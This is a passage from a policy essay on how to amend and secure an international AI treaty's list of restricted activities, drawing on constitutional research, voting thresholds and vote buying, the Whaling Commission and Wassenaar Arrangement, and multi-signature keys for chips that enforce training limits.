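National constitutions provide much better statistics, because there have been hundreds of them and their amendment rules vary widely. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) traced 792 constitutional systems from 1789 to 2006. Governments had replaced 518 of them and formally suspended another 82. The paper estimates that more than half of all constitutions last less than 20 years. Wars and regime changes often ended them, but those with flexible amendment procedures tended to last longer.

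A leader who wants to do something the constitution forbids may change the offending provision if amendment is easy, or discard the whole document if it is hard. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and replaced it with one that gave him more power.

Replacing a constitution usually changes much more than the provision that caused the trouble. When Elkins and colleagues compared constitutional texts on 92 characteristics, the old and new versions correlated at 0.98 after a year of amendments, but only 0.53 after a replacement. A government that can't get one entry on a threat list changed might similarly abandon the treaty, and negotiating a new one would put every entry at risk.

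However, survival is a poor measure of whether a constitution works. If Vargas had amended the 1934 constitution to stay in office, Elkins and colleagues would have counted it as surviving. They acknowledge that an easy procedure may tempt a leader to do this. Amending a threat list to serve a leader's own interests would be capture. Their results are good evidence that people break rigid texts, but much weaker evidence that flexible texts keep protecting anyone.

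Both flexible and hard-to-amend constitutions have also lasted a long time. Ginsburg and Melton credit Norway's flexible constitution with adapting well enough to last 200 years, The Local reported, when only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had reached 100. The US Constitution is even older and is very hard to amend. In *What Makes Constitutions Endure?* (2009), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton compare it to Jeanne Calment, the Frenchwoman who lived to 122 despite smoking until she was 117. Its survival is likewise a poor reason to make other constitutions hard to amend.

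In *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (2021), the political scientist George Tsebelis questions how far the wider results can be trusted. He points out that Elkins and colleagues inferred flexibility partly from how often countries amended their constitutions. They also included dictatorships, where the written rules may not constrain anybody. Among the democratic constitutions more than a century old that he classed as clearly rigid or clearly flexible, three were rigid and six were flexible. He treats this as only a hint in favor of flexibility, since the count leaves out all the constitutions that died.

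### Whether the formal rule matters

Designers of a threat list also need to know whether the written amendment procedure controls how often people change a text. In an early attempt to find out, Donald Lutz (1994) studied 82 constitutions, those of the 50 US states and 32 countries. His index of amendment difficulty scored each procedure by the approvals it required, with larger majorities counting as harder, and he found fewer amendments where the score was higher. But Astrid Lorenz later could not successfully apply his index to new countries, and other indexes often disagreed about which constitutions were rigid.

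Ginsburg and Melton (2015), in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, concluded that a country's habits of amendment matter more than its formal rules. Across 790 constitutions, they found no statistically significant effect of the rules, and constitutions that required larger majorities tended to be amended more often. The best predictor was how often a country had amended its previous constitution, which they used as a measure of "amendment culture", or shared attitudes about whether amending is desirable. This measure can be odd in particular cases. Albert notes in *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* that it rates American culture by the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, which nobody ever amended.

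Tsebelis replied with a study of 94 democracies. His index mostly adds up the majorities a procedure requires, so a simple majority in one chamber counts as 0.5 and a referendum adds another 0.5. Constitutions that scored one standard deviation higher had amendment rates about a third of a standard deviation lower. He also asked experts to rate each amendment's importance, and the statistical evidence for an effect was stronger for the important ones.

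In a later book chapter, *Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments*, Tsebelis explains how Ginsburg and Melton could have missed this. Most of the democracies he examined kept equally strict amendment rules when they adopted a new constitution. A country's past rate of amendment may therefore partly reflect its rules, and in a statistical model that includes both, the effect of the rules can show up as an effect of culture.

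Tsebelis makes a convincing case that the rules matter, but the effect he found accounts for only about 11 percent of the variation in how often countries amend their constitutions. He also found that rigid constitutions consistently had few amendments, while flexible ones varied widely, because countries that can amend easily don't always have a reason to.

Keeping a threat list up to date therefore requires both a procedure easy enough to allow changes and members who expect to make them. If habits are as persistent as Ginsburg and Melton believe, it would help to revise the thresholds routinely from the first year, before anyone comes to see the original numbers as sacred.

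### How blocked changes move into interpretation

People who can't amend a text may reinterpret it instead. In 1972 the US Congress proposed the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have guaranteed equal legal rights regardless of sex. It needed approval from 38 states and got only 35 before the deadline. Meanwhile, the Supreme Court struck down many laws that treated men and women differently. Law & Liberty's *The Price of an Unchanging Constitution* observes that those decisions made it steadily harder to argue that the amendment would still make much legal difference.

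Elkins and colleagues describe amendment and interpretation as partial substitutes, and interpretation may have helped the US Constitution survive. Interpretation can also change ordinary laws. *Interpreting an Unamendable Text* (Merrill 2018) includes the Sherman Antitrust Act and the Voting Rights Act among the laws that people widely assume Congress won't amend.

But reinterpretation leaves the decision to fewer people. An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs two thirds of each house of Congress and then 38 state legislatures, whereas five of the nine Supreme Court justices can change an interpretation. An adversary who could never win over 38 legislatures might influence a few court appointments.

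The harder a text is to amend, the more freedom its interpreters have, because their critics need an amendment to overrule them. If ten governments must all agree to reverse a ruling, the interpreter needs the support of only one to keep it. Tsebelis cites Santoni and Zucchini's study of Italy's Constitutional Court from 1956 to 1992, which found that the court challenged laws more often when the parties needed for an amendment were further apart. The evidence comes from a single country, but it fits the theory well.

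The AI treaty would create similar pressure. Scher and colleagues' draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters, the internal numbers that determine how it behaves. Suppose developers learn to make a model much more capable by having it write and refine a huge set of notes, without changing its parameters. The definition would arguably not cover this. If one government blocked an amendment to cover it, conscientious officials on the technical body might rule that the notes count as parameters.

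That ruling could prevent a disaster, but it would also establish that officials may stretch the definition. Their successors could use the same freedom to rule that a small network attached to a model isn't part of the model, and that training it doesn't count toward the limit. A company seeking that loophole would need to persuade a few technical officials instead of two governments.

Either government could veto such a ruling, but only if it noticed and understood it. Inspectors may make hundreds of small judgments that no diplomat reads. The Council could require a formal amendment for any ruling that changes which activities are legal. That would make it harder to loosen the rules unnoticed, but it would also prevent honest officials from closing a gap while the Council was deadlocked.

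Loose interpretation can in turn make the deadlock worse. Another essay in Law & Liberty argues that citizens will amend a constitution only if they trust judges to follow what the amendment says. A government that has watched the technical body stretch the meaning of "training run" might reject even a sensible new definition because it couldn't predict how officials would later interpret it.

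## Voting thresholds

The draft AI treaty's Executive Council deadlocks easily because it has two members and both must agree. A larger council could pass changes without unanimity. Its voting threshold would determine how many members an adversary had to win over, and whether it was easier to force a change or to block one.

### Passing and blocking

Suppose q of n members must agree to any change in the threat list. An adversary who wants a change that every other member opposes needs q votes. To block a change that every other member supports, the adversary needs n - q + 1 votes, because that leaves only q - 1 in favor. The two numbers add up to n + 1, so raising q by one makes a change one vote harder to force and one vote easier to block. If some members already agree with the adversary, it has fewer to win over. For example, if seven of ten must agree to lift a ban and three governments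 sincerely want it gone, a company needs to win over four more.

Honest members also make mistakes. The table shows what happens if each of ten members judges every proposal independently and gets one in five wrong.

| Votes required, out of ten | Votes needed to force a change | Votes needed to block a change | Chance that a harmful change passes | Chance that a warranted change fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
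| 6 | 6 | 5 | 0.6% | 3% |
| 7 | 7 | 4 | 0.09% | 12% |
| 8 | 8 | 3 | 0.008% | 32% |
| 9 | 9 | 2 | 0.0004% | 62% |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.00001% | 89% |

Raising the threshold from seven votes to ten would stop fewer than one additional harmful proposal in a thousand, but it would block another 77 of every hundred warranted ones, even without an adversary. The figures for harmful proposals are too optimistic, because members who read the same misleading study will tend to make the same mistake.

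A high threshold therefore protects a list only against adversaries who need it to change. An adversary who is content to let the list go out of date would welcome a ten-vote rule, because it makes updates harder to pass.

### The price of a vote

The number of votes an adversary needs doesn't show how much each vote would cost to buy or whether anyone would bid against the adversary. *Buying Supermajorities* (Tim Groseclose and James Snyder, 1996) models such bidding, partly to explain why winning coalitions in legislatures are often larger than necessary. In the model, one buyer makes offers, a rival responds with counteroffers, and each legislator takes the better deal.

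Imagine that a company wants a ten-member council to lift a ban, that seven members must agree, and that all ten will sell to whoever pays more. A rival would spend up to $12 million to keep the ban. If the company buys exactly seven members, the rival needs to win back only one, so the company has to pay each of them $12 million, or $84 million in all. If it buys eight, the rival has to win back two. Paying $6 million each is then enough, for a total of $48 million. Buying all ten costs just $30 million, because the rival would need four of them and the company can deter it by paying each member $3 million. In general, if the rival's budget is W, buying s members costs

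sW / (s - q + 1).

A bigger coalition isn't always cheaper. If the members disliked lifting the ban and each wanted an extra $10 million to do it, the company's cheapest option would be to buy nine members, for $126 million in total.

In the same model, if members don't care about the outcome, raising the requirement from seven votes to ten quadruples the cost of forcing a change, from $30 million to $120 million. Someone who wanted to block a change, against a rival who would spend $12 million to pass it, would pay about $17 million under the seven-vote rule and $12 million under the ten-vote rule. On these assumptions, a high threshold does more good and less harm than the head count suggests. But the result depends heavily on how much the rival would spend. If nobody would spend anything to keep the ban, the company could buy seven indifferent members for almost nothing.

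Ernesto Dal Bó's *Bribing Voters* (2007) describes an even cheaper method, in which the buyer pays more for a decisive vote than for one that makes no difference. Suppose that lifting the ban would cost each of the ten members $10 million. The company promises each member who votes to lift it $11 million if that vote is decisive and $1,000 if it isn't.

Each member can then reason that voting to lift the ban leaves them better off. If their vote is decisive, the $11 million more than covers their loss. If it isn't, their vote doesn't change the outcome, so they might as well take the $1,000. All ten vote to lift the ban. Since only seven votes were needed, none was decisive, and the company pays $10,000 for a decision that costs the members $100 million.

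The scheme works only if the members believe the company would pay the $77 million it would owe if exactly seven of them voted its way, since all seven votes would then be decisive. The company must also be able to see how everyone voted, and the members must be unable to bind one another to refuse. Real bribery is probably seldom this simple, but a lobbyist who tells a delegate that a proposal will pass anyway, so she may as well be on the winning side, is making much the same argument.

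This trick fails under a unanimity rule if the company wants to pass a change, because all ten votes in favor are decisive and the company would owe $110 million. The trick still works for blocking a change. If all ten members vote against a proposal, no single vote was decisive, so the company again pays almost nothing.

### Secret ballots

A secret ballot makes votes harder to buy, because a member can take the money and vote as they please. The buyer can instead promise certain members a reward if the ban is lifted, but this is much more expensive. In the last example, the company would have to offer at least seven members more than $10 million each, so secrecy would raise its cost from $10,000 to over $70 million.

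A secret ballot fails if the count reveals how each member voted, as a ten-to-zero count does. The council could avoid this by announcing only whether a proposal passed, but under a unanimity rule, even that would reveal that every member had voted for a successful proposal. A secret ballot therefore suits unanimity badly, because a vote buyer could still check that members had voted for a change, while nobody would know whom to blame for blocking one.

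Secrecy also does not stop people who are determined to buy votes. The executive committee of FIFA, which governs world soccer, chose the hosts of the 2018 and 2022 World Cups by secret ballot in 2010, and US prosecutors later alleged that several members had taken bribes for their votes. Secret ballots also prevent citizens from learning how their government's delegate voted, which is a serious drawback on a council of governments, though perhaps a smaller one on a panel of independent experts.

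### The International Whaling Commission

Countries have fought over the International Whaling Commission's Schedule under a high voting threshold for more than forty years. The Schedule regulates whaling by setting out the protected species, catch limits, seasons and sanctuaries. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024), amending the Schedule takes three quarters of the votes, while a resolution, which cannot change it, takes a simple majority. Each member has one vote and abstentions don't count, so an amendment passes when at least three members vote for it for every one that votes against.

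In 1982 the members of the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7 for a moratorium on commercial whaling, which took effect in 1986. Adopting the moratorium required a three-quarters majority, and so does lifting it. In June 2006 supporters of whaling won a vote by 33 to 32 on a declaration that called for the commission to return to "normalizing" its functions, by which they meant managing whaling. Campaigners quoted in Scoop's *Japan seize majority at whaling commission* blamed Denmark for the result. The declaration could not lift the moratorium. In Scoop's *Diplomacy maintains the status quo on whaling*, the Australian senator Rachel Siewert said that Japan would need 53 votes for that, three quarters of the commission's 70 members.

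With a 33 to 32 majority, the pro-whaling side could have reached three quarters of the vote by converting 16 opponents. Without converting anyone, it would have needed 63 new supporting members, because 32 opponents can block any proposal with fewer than 96 supporters.

The threshold has also blocked opponents of whaling. Brazil and its allies have repeatedly proposed a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic since 1998. The vote counts for 2016 come from IFAW's *Pro-whaling countries once again harpoon plans for a South Atlantic Whale Sanctuary*, and those for 2018 and 2024 come from Earth Negotiations Bulletin. *Internationale Walfangkonferenz* (Gysin, 2026) reported that the proposal fell four votes short of the 43 it needed in October 2026, which implies 39 votes in favor. If 43 was three quarters of the votes cast, it also implies 18 against.

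| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Share in favor | Opponents who would have had to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 38 | 24 | 2 | 61% | 9 |
| 2018 | 39 | 25 | 3 | 61% | 9 |
| 2024 | 40 | 14 | 3 | 74% | 1 |
| 2026 | 39 | 18 (inferred) | unknown | 68% | 4 |

In 2024, 14 countries blocked a proposal at the International Whaling Commission for a South Atlantic whale sanctuary. It needed three quarters of the 54 votes cast, or 41, and got 40. Humane Society International's *Bitter disappointment as pro-whaling nations at IWC block South Atlantic whale sanctuary* put the shortfall at "one or two votes". One vote would have been enough if an opponent had switched sides or abstained. If all 14 had still voted against it, the sanctuary would have needed two of the three abstainers, since 41 to 14 is slightly below three quarters.

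Support for the sanctuary hardly changed in ten years, and the proposal came close to passing in 2024 mostly because fewer opponents voted. Delegates from several developing countries had trouble getting visas for the meeting in Peru, and the commission's own chair, Amadou Telivel Diallo of Guinea, never arrived. Antigua and Barbuda, which opposed the sanctuary, complained of a "lack of balance" in the room. Members that owe fees can also lose their votes. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that nine countries gained voting rights during the meeting, some helped by a ruling from the acting chair that relaxed the rules on arrears. All 57 countries with voting rights then took part in the vote on the sanctuary. The margin was one vote, far smaller than the number of countries that had gained voting rights during the meeting, whichever way they voted.

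In 2026 Greenpeace pointed out that two supporters, Finland and Luxembourg, had stayed away. On the inferred count, their votes would have made the vote 41 to 18, or 69 percent, so their absence didn't decide the result.

If a body counts only the votes cast, an adversary has reason to keep opponents out of the room, perhaps by delaying a visa. If it counts every member, each absence has the same effect as a vote against. At the International Whaling Commission in 2024, three quarters of all 88 members would have been 66 votes, more than the number of countries that could vote.

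Absence can also block a vote directly. In 2022 a group of members, which Humane Society International said included Iceland, Antigua and Barbuda, Cambodia and Morocco, stayed out of the room so that the meeting would lack a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid decision, and the sanctuary never came to a vote. If a body has 60 members, requires 31 to be present, and 40 turn up, any ten can stop all business by walking out, including votes that need only a simple majority. In 2024 the acting chair put all the decisions into one session and ruled that a quorum at the start would hold until the end, so a walkout halfway through could not have stopped them.

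The pro-whaling side has done no better at changing the Schedule. In 1994 the commission endorsed its scientists' method for setting safe catch limits if whaling resumed. The members never agreed on how to inspect the catch, and by 2007 they had given up trying. At the 2026 meeting, Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Kessler, 2026) reports that Grenada withdrew it on the last day, so the commission never voted on it. OceanCare's *IWC70* adds that Antigua and Barbuda then tried to block the commission's budget and failed. The commission customarily approves its budget by consensus. In a civilizational defense, the same custom could let a few members apply pressure without changing the threat list.

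### Whether aid bought votes

Most of the commission's members don't hunt whales, so their governments may not care much how they vote. Any country can join for a modest fee, and both sides gained members this way. A rush of new members without whaling industries, most of them wealthy, helped pass the moratorium in 1982. From 1991 to 2006 the membership grew from 40 to 70, and many of the newcomers voted with Japan, including landlocked Mongolia and Mali. Critics accused Japan of paying for this support with foreign aid.

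In *Foreign aid and voting in international organizations*, Dippel (2015) tested the accusation with voting records from 1991 to 2006. Japan consistently favored whaling, while the United States, Britain and France almost always opposed it. Britain voted with Japan on four of 163 proposals. Dippel classed a country as pro-whaling in any year when it voted with Japan more than 75 percent of the time. He then compared how aid from Japan and from the other three donors changed when the same country joined the pro-whaling side. A general change in the country's need for aid should affect aid from all four donors, so the comparison helps distinguish it from a reward from Japan.

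Japanese aid rose by about $9 per person a year after a country joined and by another $9 the following year, then stayed at the higher level. For a country of 70,000 people, roughly the population of Dominica, the combined increase would be about $1.3 million a year. Aid from the other side fell by about $15 per person in the first year and ended up about $19 lower.

Japan's aid increased only after countries had joined, which fits a reward. The cuts by the other donors are harder to interpret, because their aid was already falling before countries joined. Those donors may have punished countries for joining, or countries that were losing Western aid may have joined in search of a new patron. Dippel finds some evidence of punishment beyond the earlier decline, but he can't fully separate the two explanations.

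The study doesn't prove that anyone struck a bargain, because a country that was growing closer to Japan for other reasons might have received more aid and voted with Japan anyway. Still, the study is better evidence than earlier research that looked only at Japanese aid. When Dippel repeated two such earlier studies with standard statistical corrections, their results no longer held.

Votes on a threat list might cost more to buy than votes on whaling, since every member would have a stake in preventing a catastrophe. But a few million dollars would be a lot of money to a small country, which might think its vote on a technical definition mattered very little. Open membership makes this worse, because a buyer can look for the cheapest votes anywhere in the world. A defense would do better to keep a fixed list of voting members, or at least make newcomers wait several years before they can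 vote.

The commission votes openly, so donors could reward votes and Dippel could study them. Japan proposed secret ballots at every meeting from 2001 to 2006. That seems odd for a country accused of buying votes, because secrecy would have made it harder for Japan to check whether it had got them. But secrecy could also have shielded Japan's supporters from retaliation by the United States, Britain and France. Pressure remains a problem. After the 2024 vote, Benin's delegate said he had experienced "actions of influence and intimidation".

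### Japan leaves

In September 2018 Japan proposed a package that would have allowed some commercial whaling and let a simple majority pass some amendments to the Schedule. Members rejected it by 41 votes to 27. Japan withdrew from the commission in 2019, ended its whaling in the Antarctic and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. It has since begun hunting fin whales in the North Pacific, where the commission's scientists last assessed that species in 1975.

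A member can also exempt itself from an amendment without leaving, by objecting in time. Norway did so in 1982 and still hunts whales. Iceland left in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with an objection to the moratorium. A high threshold kept the moratorium in the Schedule but couldn't make these three countries obey it.

The ban has nevertheless coincided with a large fall in whaling. Fleets killed nearly 70,000 whales a year in the 1960s. Norway, Japan and Iceland caught 825 in 2023, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *South Atlantic Whale Sanctuary Plan Blocked at Int'l Meeting*. Weak demand for whale meat explains part of the fall and also limits the damage from defection. A country that left an AI treaty to train a more powerful model could do far more harm than one whaling fleet.

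Japan's departure from the International Whaling Commission did not end the deadlock either. Astro Awani's *Cadangan wujudkan santuari paus Atlantik Selatan sekali lagi terhalang* describes Japan's alliance with African and Caribbean members, which conservation groups regard as representing Japan's interests there. An adversary that gives up its vote can still block amendments if enough of its allies remain members.

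### When everyone must agree

Onni Aarne and James Petrie considered a unanimity rule for self-enforcing AI chips in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. The chips could check cryptographically that every approver had signed an update. Requiring consensus would prevent any one approver, or any majority, from abusing the power to change the rules. But nobody could tighten a safety limit further than the most risk-tolerant approver would accept.

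This is a special case of a general result. If members are ordered by the training limit each prefers, from lowest to highest, and q of n must agree to a change, then a limit cannot be changed when it lies between the preferences of member n - q + 1 and member q. The political scientist Keith Krehbiel called such a range a "gridlock interval" in *Pivotal Politics* (1998). Under unanimity, it stretches from the preference of the most cautious member to that of the most risk-tolerant. The cautious member can block loosening too, so the original limit would stay in place if nothing else changed.

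But a defense has to tighten its limit repeatedly just to keep pace with better training methods. Suppose that ten governments prefer limits that rise in equal steps from 10^23 to 10^27.5 operations, and that the current limit is 10^25.5. If better methods lower every government's preferred limit sixfold a year, a council that needs six votes could start tightening almost immediately. One that needs seven would wait about eight months, and one that needs all ten would wait about two years and seven months. During that last wait, nine governments might agree that the limit was too loose.

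A supermajority rule would avoid this, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept one that could bind them against their will. A government that let seven of ten others rewrite the rules on its AI chips would be giving them power over its economy and possibly its military. The International Monetary Fund offers a precedent for the veto that powerful states ask for instead. Its most important decisions need 85 percent of the votes, and the United States can block them alone because it holds about 16.5 percent.

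A threshold can offer a state some protection without giving it a veto. If a council has n members and a change needs q votes, a group of m allies can block any change when q is at least n - m + 1. For example, if a ten-member council has four neutral members and two rival groups of three, and a change needs eight votes, either group can block a change that all three of its members fear. An adversary who wants to block a change must win over three members, instead of the one it would need if every member had a veto, and a single reckless government can no longer set the level of safety. The United States and China might still refuse this arrangement, since each would have to trust two allies to stand by it for decades.

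### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement maintain common lists of weapons and dual-use technologies (those with both civilian and military uses), and each member controls exports under its own laws. Changing the lists requires every member's agreement, so Russia, a member since the arrangement began in 1996, can block any change even though it has become an adversary of most of the others.

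After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it had strong reason to oppose new controls, many of which would have made it harder for its own armed forces to get advanced technology. Members have since agreed on some minor and technical edits, but Russia has blocked many important additions. It couldn't remove existing entries, because that would also have required consensus. As expected from the arithmetic, the consensus rule protected the old list well but let a single member stop it from growing.

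The other members began to adopt export controls outside the list. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of advanced chip-making equipment, as the United States had done the previous year. Spain, France, Britain, Canada and the Netherlands each adopted controls on quantum computers, with the same threshold of 34 qubits, the basic units of such a machine. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department introduced controls on quantum computers and several other technologies, and waived license requirements for many exports to countries with matching rules. A year later the European Commission added similar items to the EU's list, including some that the Wassenaar group had not adopted because one or more members blocked them.

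These governments showed that countries can still act when a shared list is blocked. They could act without Russia because a small number of mostly friendly countries make the most advanced equipment, and they kept some of the benefit of a common list by matching their wording. But companies now have to follow several lists that may come to differ, and countries outside the informal group have no obligation to copy them. An adversary who wants an entry removed can also try to persuade one national ministry at a time instead of all 42 governments.

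This way around a veto works much less well when a ban needs everyone to comply. The governments that manage fishing around Antarctica also decide by consensus. They agreed on a large marine reserve in the Ross Sea in 2016, but their latest meeting ended without any new reserves or changes to the fishing rules, as Heilprin (2026) reported in *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*. Countries that want another reserve can keep their own ships out of the area, but other countries' ships can still fish there. A few governments that lowered their own limits on AI training would have the same problem, unless they also controlled the chips that everyone else needed.

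## Keys shared among several parties

A vote on a threat list achieves little if the machines that enforce the list can load a version that nobody voted for. A corrupt official could send a false update, or a government could quietly install weaker rules in its own data centers. The machines can prevent some of this by rejecting any new list that lacks digital signatures from at least k of n named parties, an arrangement called a k-of-n key.

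The arithmetic of voting still applies when keys replace votes. But a thief can copy a key without persuading its holder, and a holder who loses a key can't approve a change they support.

### How a chip checks a new list

The most detailed design, in Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), is for AI chips. It would give each chip a "guarantee processor", a small computer that checks what the chip is doing and can block work that breaks the current rules. An enclosure would protect both from tampering. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys inside. Petrie and colleagues add that it could also ruin the chip by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses.

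The design relies on ordinary digital signatures. Each approver has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may see. The private key produces a signature for a particular file. The public key lets others check that signature but doesn't let them make a new one.

Suppose there are five approvers, and three of them must agree to lower the training limit from 10^24 operations to 10^23. The update would work like this:

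1. During assembly, the manufacturer stores all five public keys in the guarantee processor.
2. The approvers write a file containing the new rules and compute its hash, which changes if anyone alters a single character.
3. At least three approvers sign the hash with their private keys.
4. Somebody delivers the file and the signatures to the chip's owner. The delivery needn't be secure, because the chip will detect any tampering.
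5. The guarantee processor computes the hash for itself and goes through the signatures. It skips any from an unknown signer and any second signature from the same signer. Once it has counted three valid ones, it accepts the file.
6. Before installing the file, the processor checks that its version number is higher than the last one it stored. Otherwise an adversary could reinstall an old and weaker list, which would still have genuine signatures.

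An owner who preferred the old rules could just never load the new file. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne would make chips stop working unless they regularly receive a license. Each license would also state the oldest version of the rules that the chip may run.

*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar process for rules that limit the commands an AI can give to a machine such as a car. The signers use a terminal that stays offline, and the private key never leaves a chip in a USB device, which makes the key hard to copy. The chip receives only a hash of the rules and returns a signature, so it can't show the signer what they are signing. If somebody has corrupted the terminal, it could display one set of rules and send the chip the hash of another. Wang and colleagues rely on further checks of the terminal's software to prevent this, and leave physical attacks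 out of their analysis.

Different changes can require different numbers of signatures. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for an update to the whole system and a smaller majority for changing a number within a fixed range. Three approvers could then move the training limit anywhere between 10^23 and 10^24, but not abolish it, because the chip would reject a number outside the range.

An update can also replace the approvers or change how many must sign. Anyone who holds enough keys to approve such an update, even briefly, could install their own keys and lock everyone else out. A theft that would otherwise allow one bad amendment could therefore give the thief permanent control of the list.

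Different groups of approvers might also sign conflicting lists. If two signatures out of five were enough, two pairs of approvers could each approve a list that the other pair had never seen. With three out of five, any two approving groups share at least one member, so two conflicting lists can be approved only if somebody signs both. With four out of five, at least three approvers would have to sign both. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests keeping each approver's private key inside a separate guarantee processor, which would number every signature and would not produce two that conflict.

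An approver's signature proves that the approver signed an update. Proving that an approver did not sign one is harder, and Petrie and Aarne think it would probably take evidence from every device that holds the approver's key. If enough approvers were dishonest, they could therefore secretly sign a lenient list for one favored data center.

All of this assumes that the chip checks signatures reliably. Petrie and Aarne warn that disturbing a chip's power supply at the right moment can make it accept an invalid signature, although designers know of defenses against this. They also think governments can probably defeat today's best enclosures. Nobody knows what that would cost per chip, which matters because a large training run needs thousands of them.

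### Splitting a single key

The approvers could instead share one key that none of them can use alone. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple way to do this in *How to Share a Secret* (1979).

Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two of five people should be able to recover it. Draw a line that starts at a height of 7 and has a random slope, say 4. Its height at position x is 7 + 4x, so the people at positions 1 to 5 receive 11, 15, 19, 23 and 27. One person knows only a single point, and lines with any starting height can pass through it. But the first two people can see that the line rises by 4 between their positions, so they subtract 4 from 11 and get 7.

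A scheme that requires three people uses a parabola, because three points determine a parabola. In general, a curve with k coefficients requires k people. Real versions use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, which ensures that k - 1 people together learn nothing about the secret.

To use a key split by Shamir's method, the holders must combine their shares, and whatever machine combines them briefly has the whole key. A thief who controls the machine at that moment can copy the key without stealing any of the shares.

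Threshold signatures avoid this by combining the results of using the shares instead of the shares themselves. In the example, the secret equals twice the first share minus the second, since 2 × 11 - 15 = 7. One signature scheme, called BLS after the cryptographers Dan Boneh, Ben Lynn and Hovav Shacham, converts a message into a point M on an elliptic curve, and the signature is the secret times M. The first holder sends 11M and the second sends 15M. Anyone can then compute

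2(11M) - 15M = 7M,

which is a valid signature. As with the points in Dual EC, nobody knows a practical way to get from 11M back to 11, so the holders have signed the message without revealing their shares or assembling the key.

The holders can also create the key without any of them ever knowing it. Each holder draws a random line and gives every holder one point on it. Each holder then adds up the points they have received. The totals lie on a new line, and nobody knows its starting point, which is the key.

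A chip can check a threshold signature in the same way as an ordinary signature from one party. The holders are easy to change because the public key stored on the chip can stay the same. However, the signature usually doesn't reveal which holders approved a change. For a threat list, the separate signatures in Petrie and Aarne's design are probably better, since the public should be able to find out who approved an amendment. Using separate keys also means there is no combined secret to steal.

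### The tradeoff with five keys

Suppose that over ten years a thief has a 10% chance of copying each of five keys, and each holder has a separate 10% chance of losing theirs. If three signatures are necessary, the chance that the thief gets at least three keys is

10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 = 0.00856,

or 0.86%. The list freezes if the holders lose so many keys that they can no longer approve anything. The last column of the table adds a 1% chance of a common-cause failure, meaning a single event that exposes all five keys.

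| Signatures required, out of five | Chance that a thief can change the list | Chance that losses freeze the list | Chance that a thief can change the list, including a 1% common-cause failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% | 42% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 0.86% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% | 1.05% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% | 1.001% |

A single key would have a 10% chance of theft and a 10% chance of loss. Requiring three of five keys makes both risks much lower, and using more keys reduces them further if the keys are independent. With five of nine, each risk falls to about 0.09%.

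Requiring five signatures instead of three would make a successful theft more than 800 times less likely if there were no common-cause failure. With that failure included, the risk of theft falls only from 1.8% to 1.0%, while the risk of a frozen list still rises to 41%. When four of the five signatures are required, the common cause accounts for about 96% of the risk of theft. Halving the chance of a common-cause failure would therefore nearly halve that risk, whereas requiring the fifth signature would reduce it by less than a twentieth.

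The 1% is made up, but failures of this kind do happen. White's *At least $86 million stolen via tampered Ledger hardware wallets* describes thieves who emptied more than 300 devices used to keep cryptocurrency keys offline. The devices appear to have come from one reseller in Southeast Asia. Researchers who opened some of them found an extra chip and antenna, which captured the owner's secret and sent it to the thieves. Five approvers who bought their signing devices from that reseller could have had all five keys stolen, even if they lived in different countries and had never met.

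A much larger number of holders didn't protect Chainflip, a service for exchanging cryptocurrencies. It divided its signing key among 150 computers, required 100 of them to sign, and changed the key every three days. White reports in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* that a thief still took about $12 million in a transaction signed with that key. The thief is unlikely to have broken into 100 computers one by one in three days. Chainflip told the thief that it had found out how the key was exposed, but had not published an explanation.

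Approvers can reduce the risk that one flaw compromises several of their devices by buying from different makers and running different software. Petrie and Aarne propose a similar safeguard inside the chip, where three guarantee processors from different manufacturers would run the same instructions and settle disagreements by a two-thirds vote.

### The internet's root zone

The best-documented k-of-n system protects the root zone, the first in a chain of directories that computers use to find the right machine for a web address. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) holds the key used to authenticate the keys that sign the root zone. A thief with access to IANA's key could help forge entries for any address whose visitors rely on those signatures.

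IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the operator to keep the root key in tamper-resistant machines at secure facilities. Activating a machine takes three of seven "crypto officers". They must come from separate organizations and have no affiliation with the operator, its parent organization ICANN, or Verisign, which signs the root zone itself.

The officers keep the keys to safe deposit boxes, which hold the smartcards that activate the machines. They don't carry the root key itself. Every smartcard has the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes in its policy. Knowing the PIN wouldn't help a burglar much, because activating the machines takes three officers in a guarded room with the right cards.

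Seven other people hold recovery shares, and any five of them can rebuild the key that protects the backups if the machines fail. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* shows that officers usually meet four times a year, so it matters that any three of the seven officers can do the work. The recovery shares may never be needed, which makes a higher threshold more tolerable, although losing three shares would prevent the remaining holders from rebuilding the key. Each holder has to prove every year that they still have their share.

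Independent officers can still depend on the same equipment. In February 2020, IANA postponed a signing ceremony for several days because the lock on a safe failed. Two months later, when the pandemic made travel difficult, it changed its policy so it could produce signatures further ahead than usual and store them. A council could also sign emergency amendments to a threat list in advance, but whoever guarded the signed amendments could then use them without the council's further approval.

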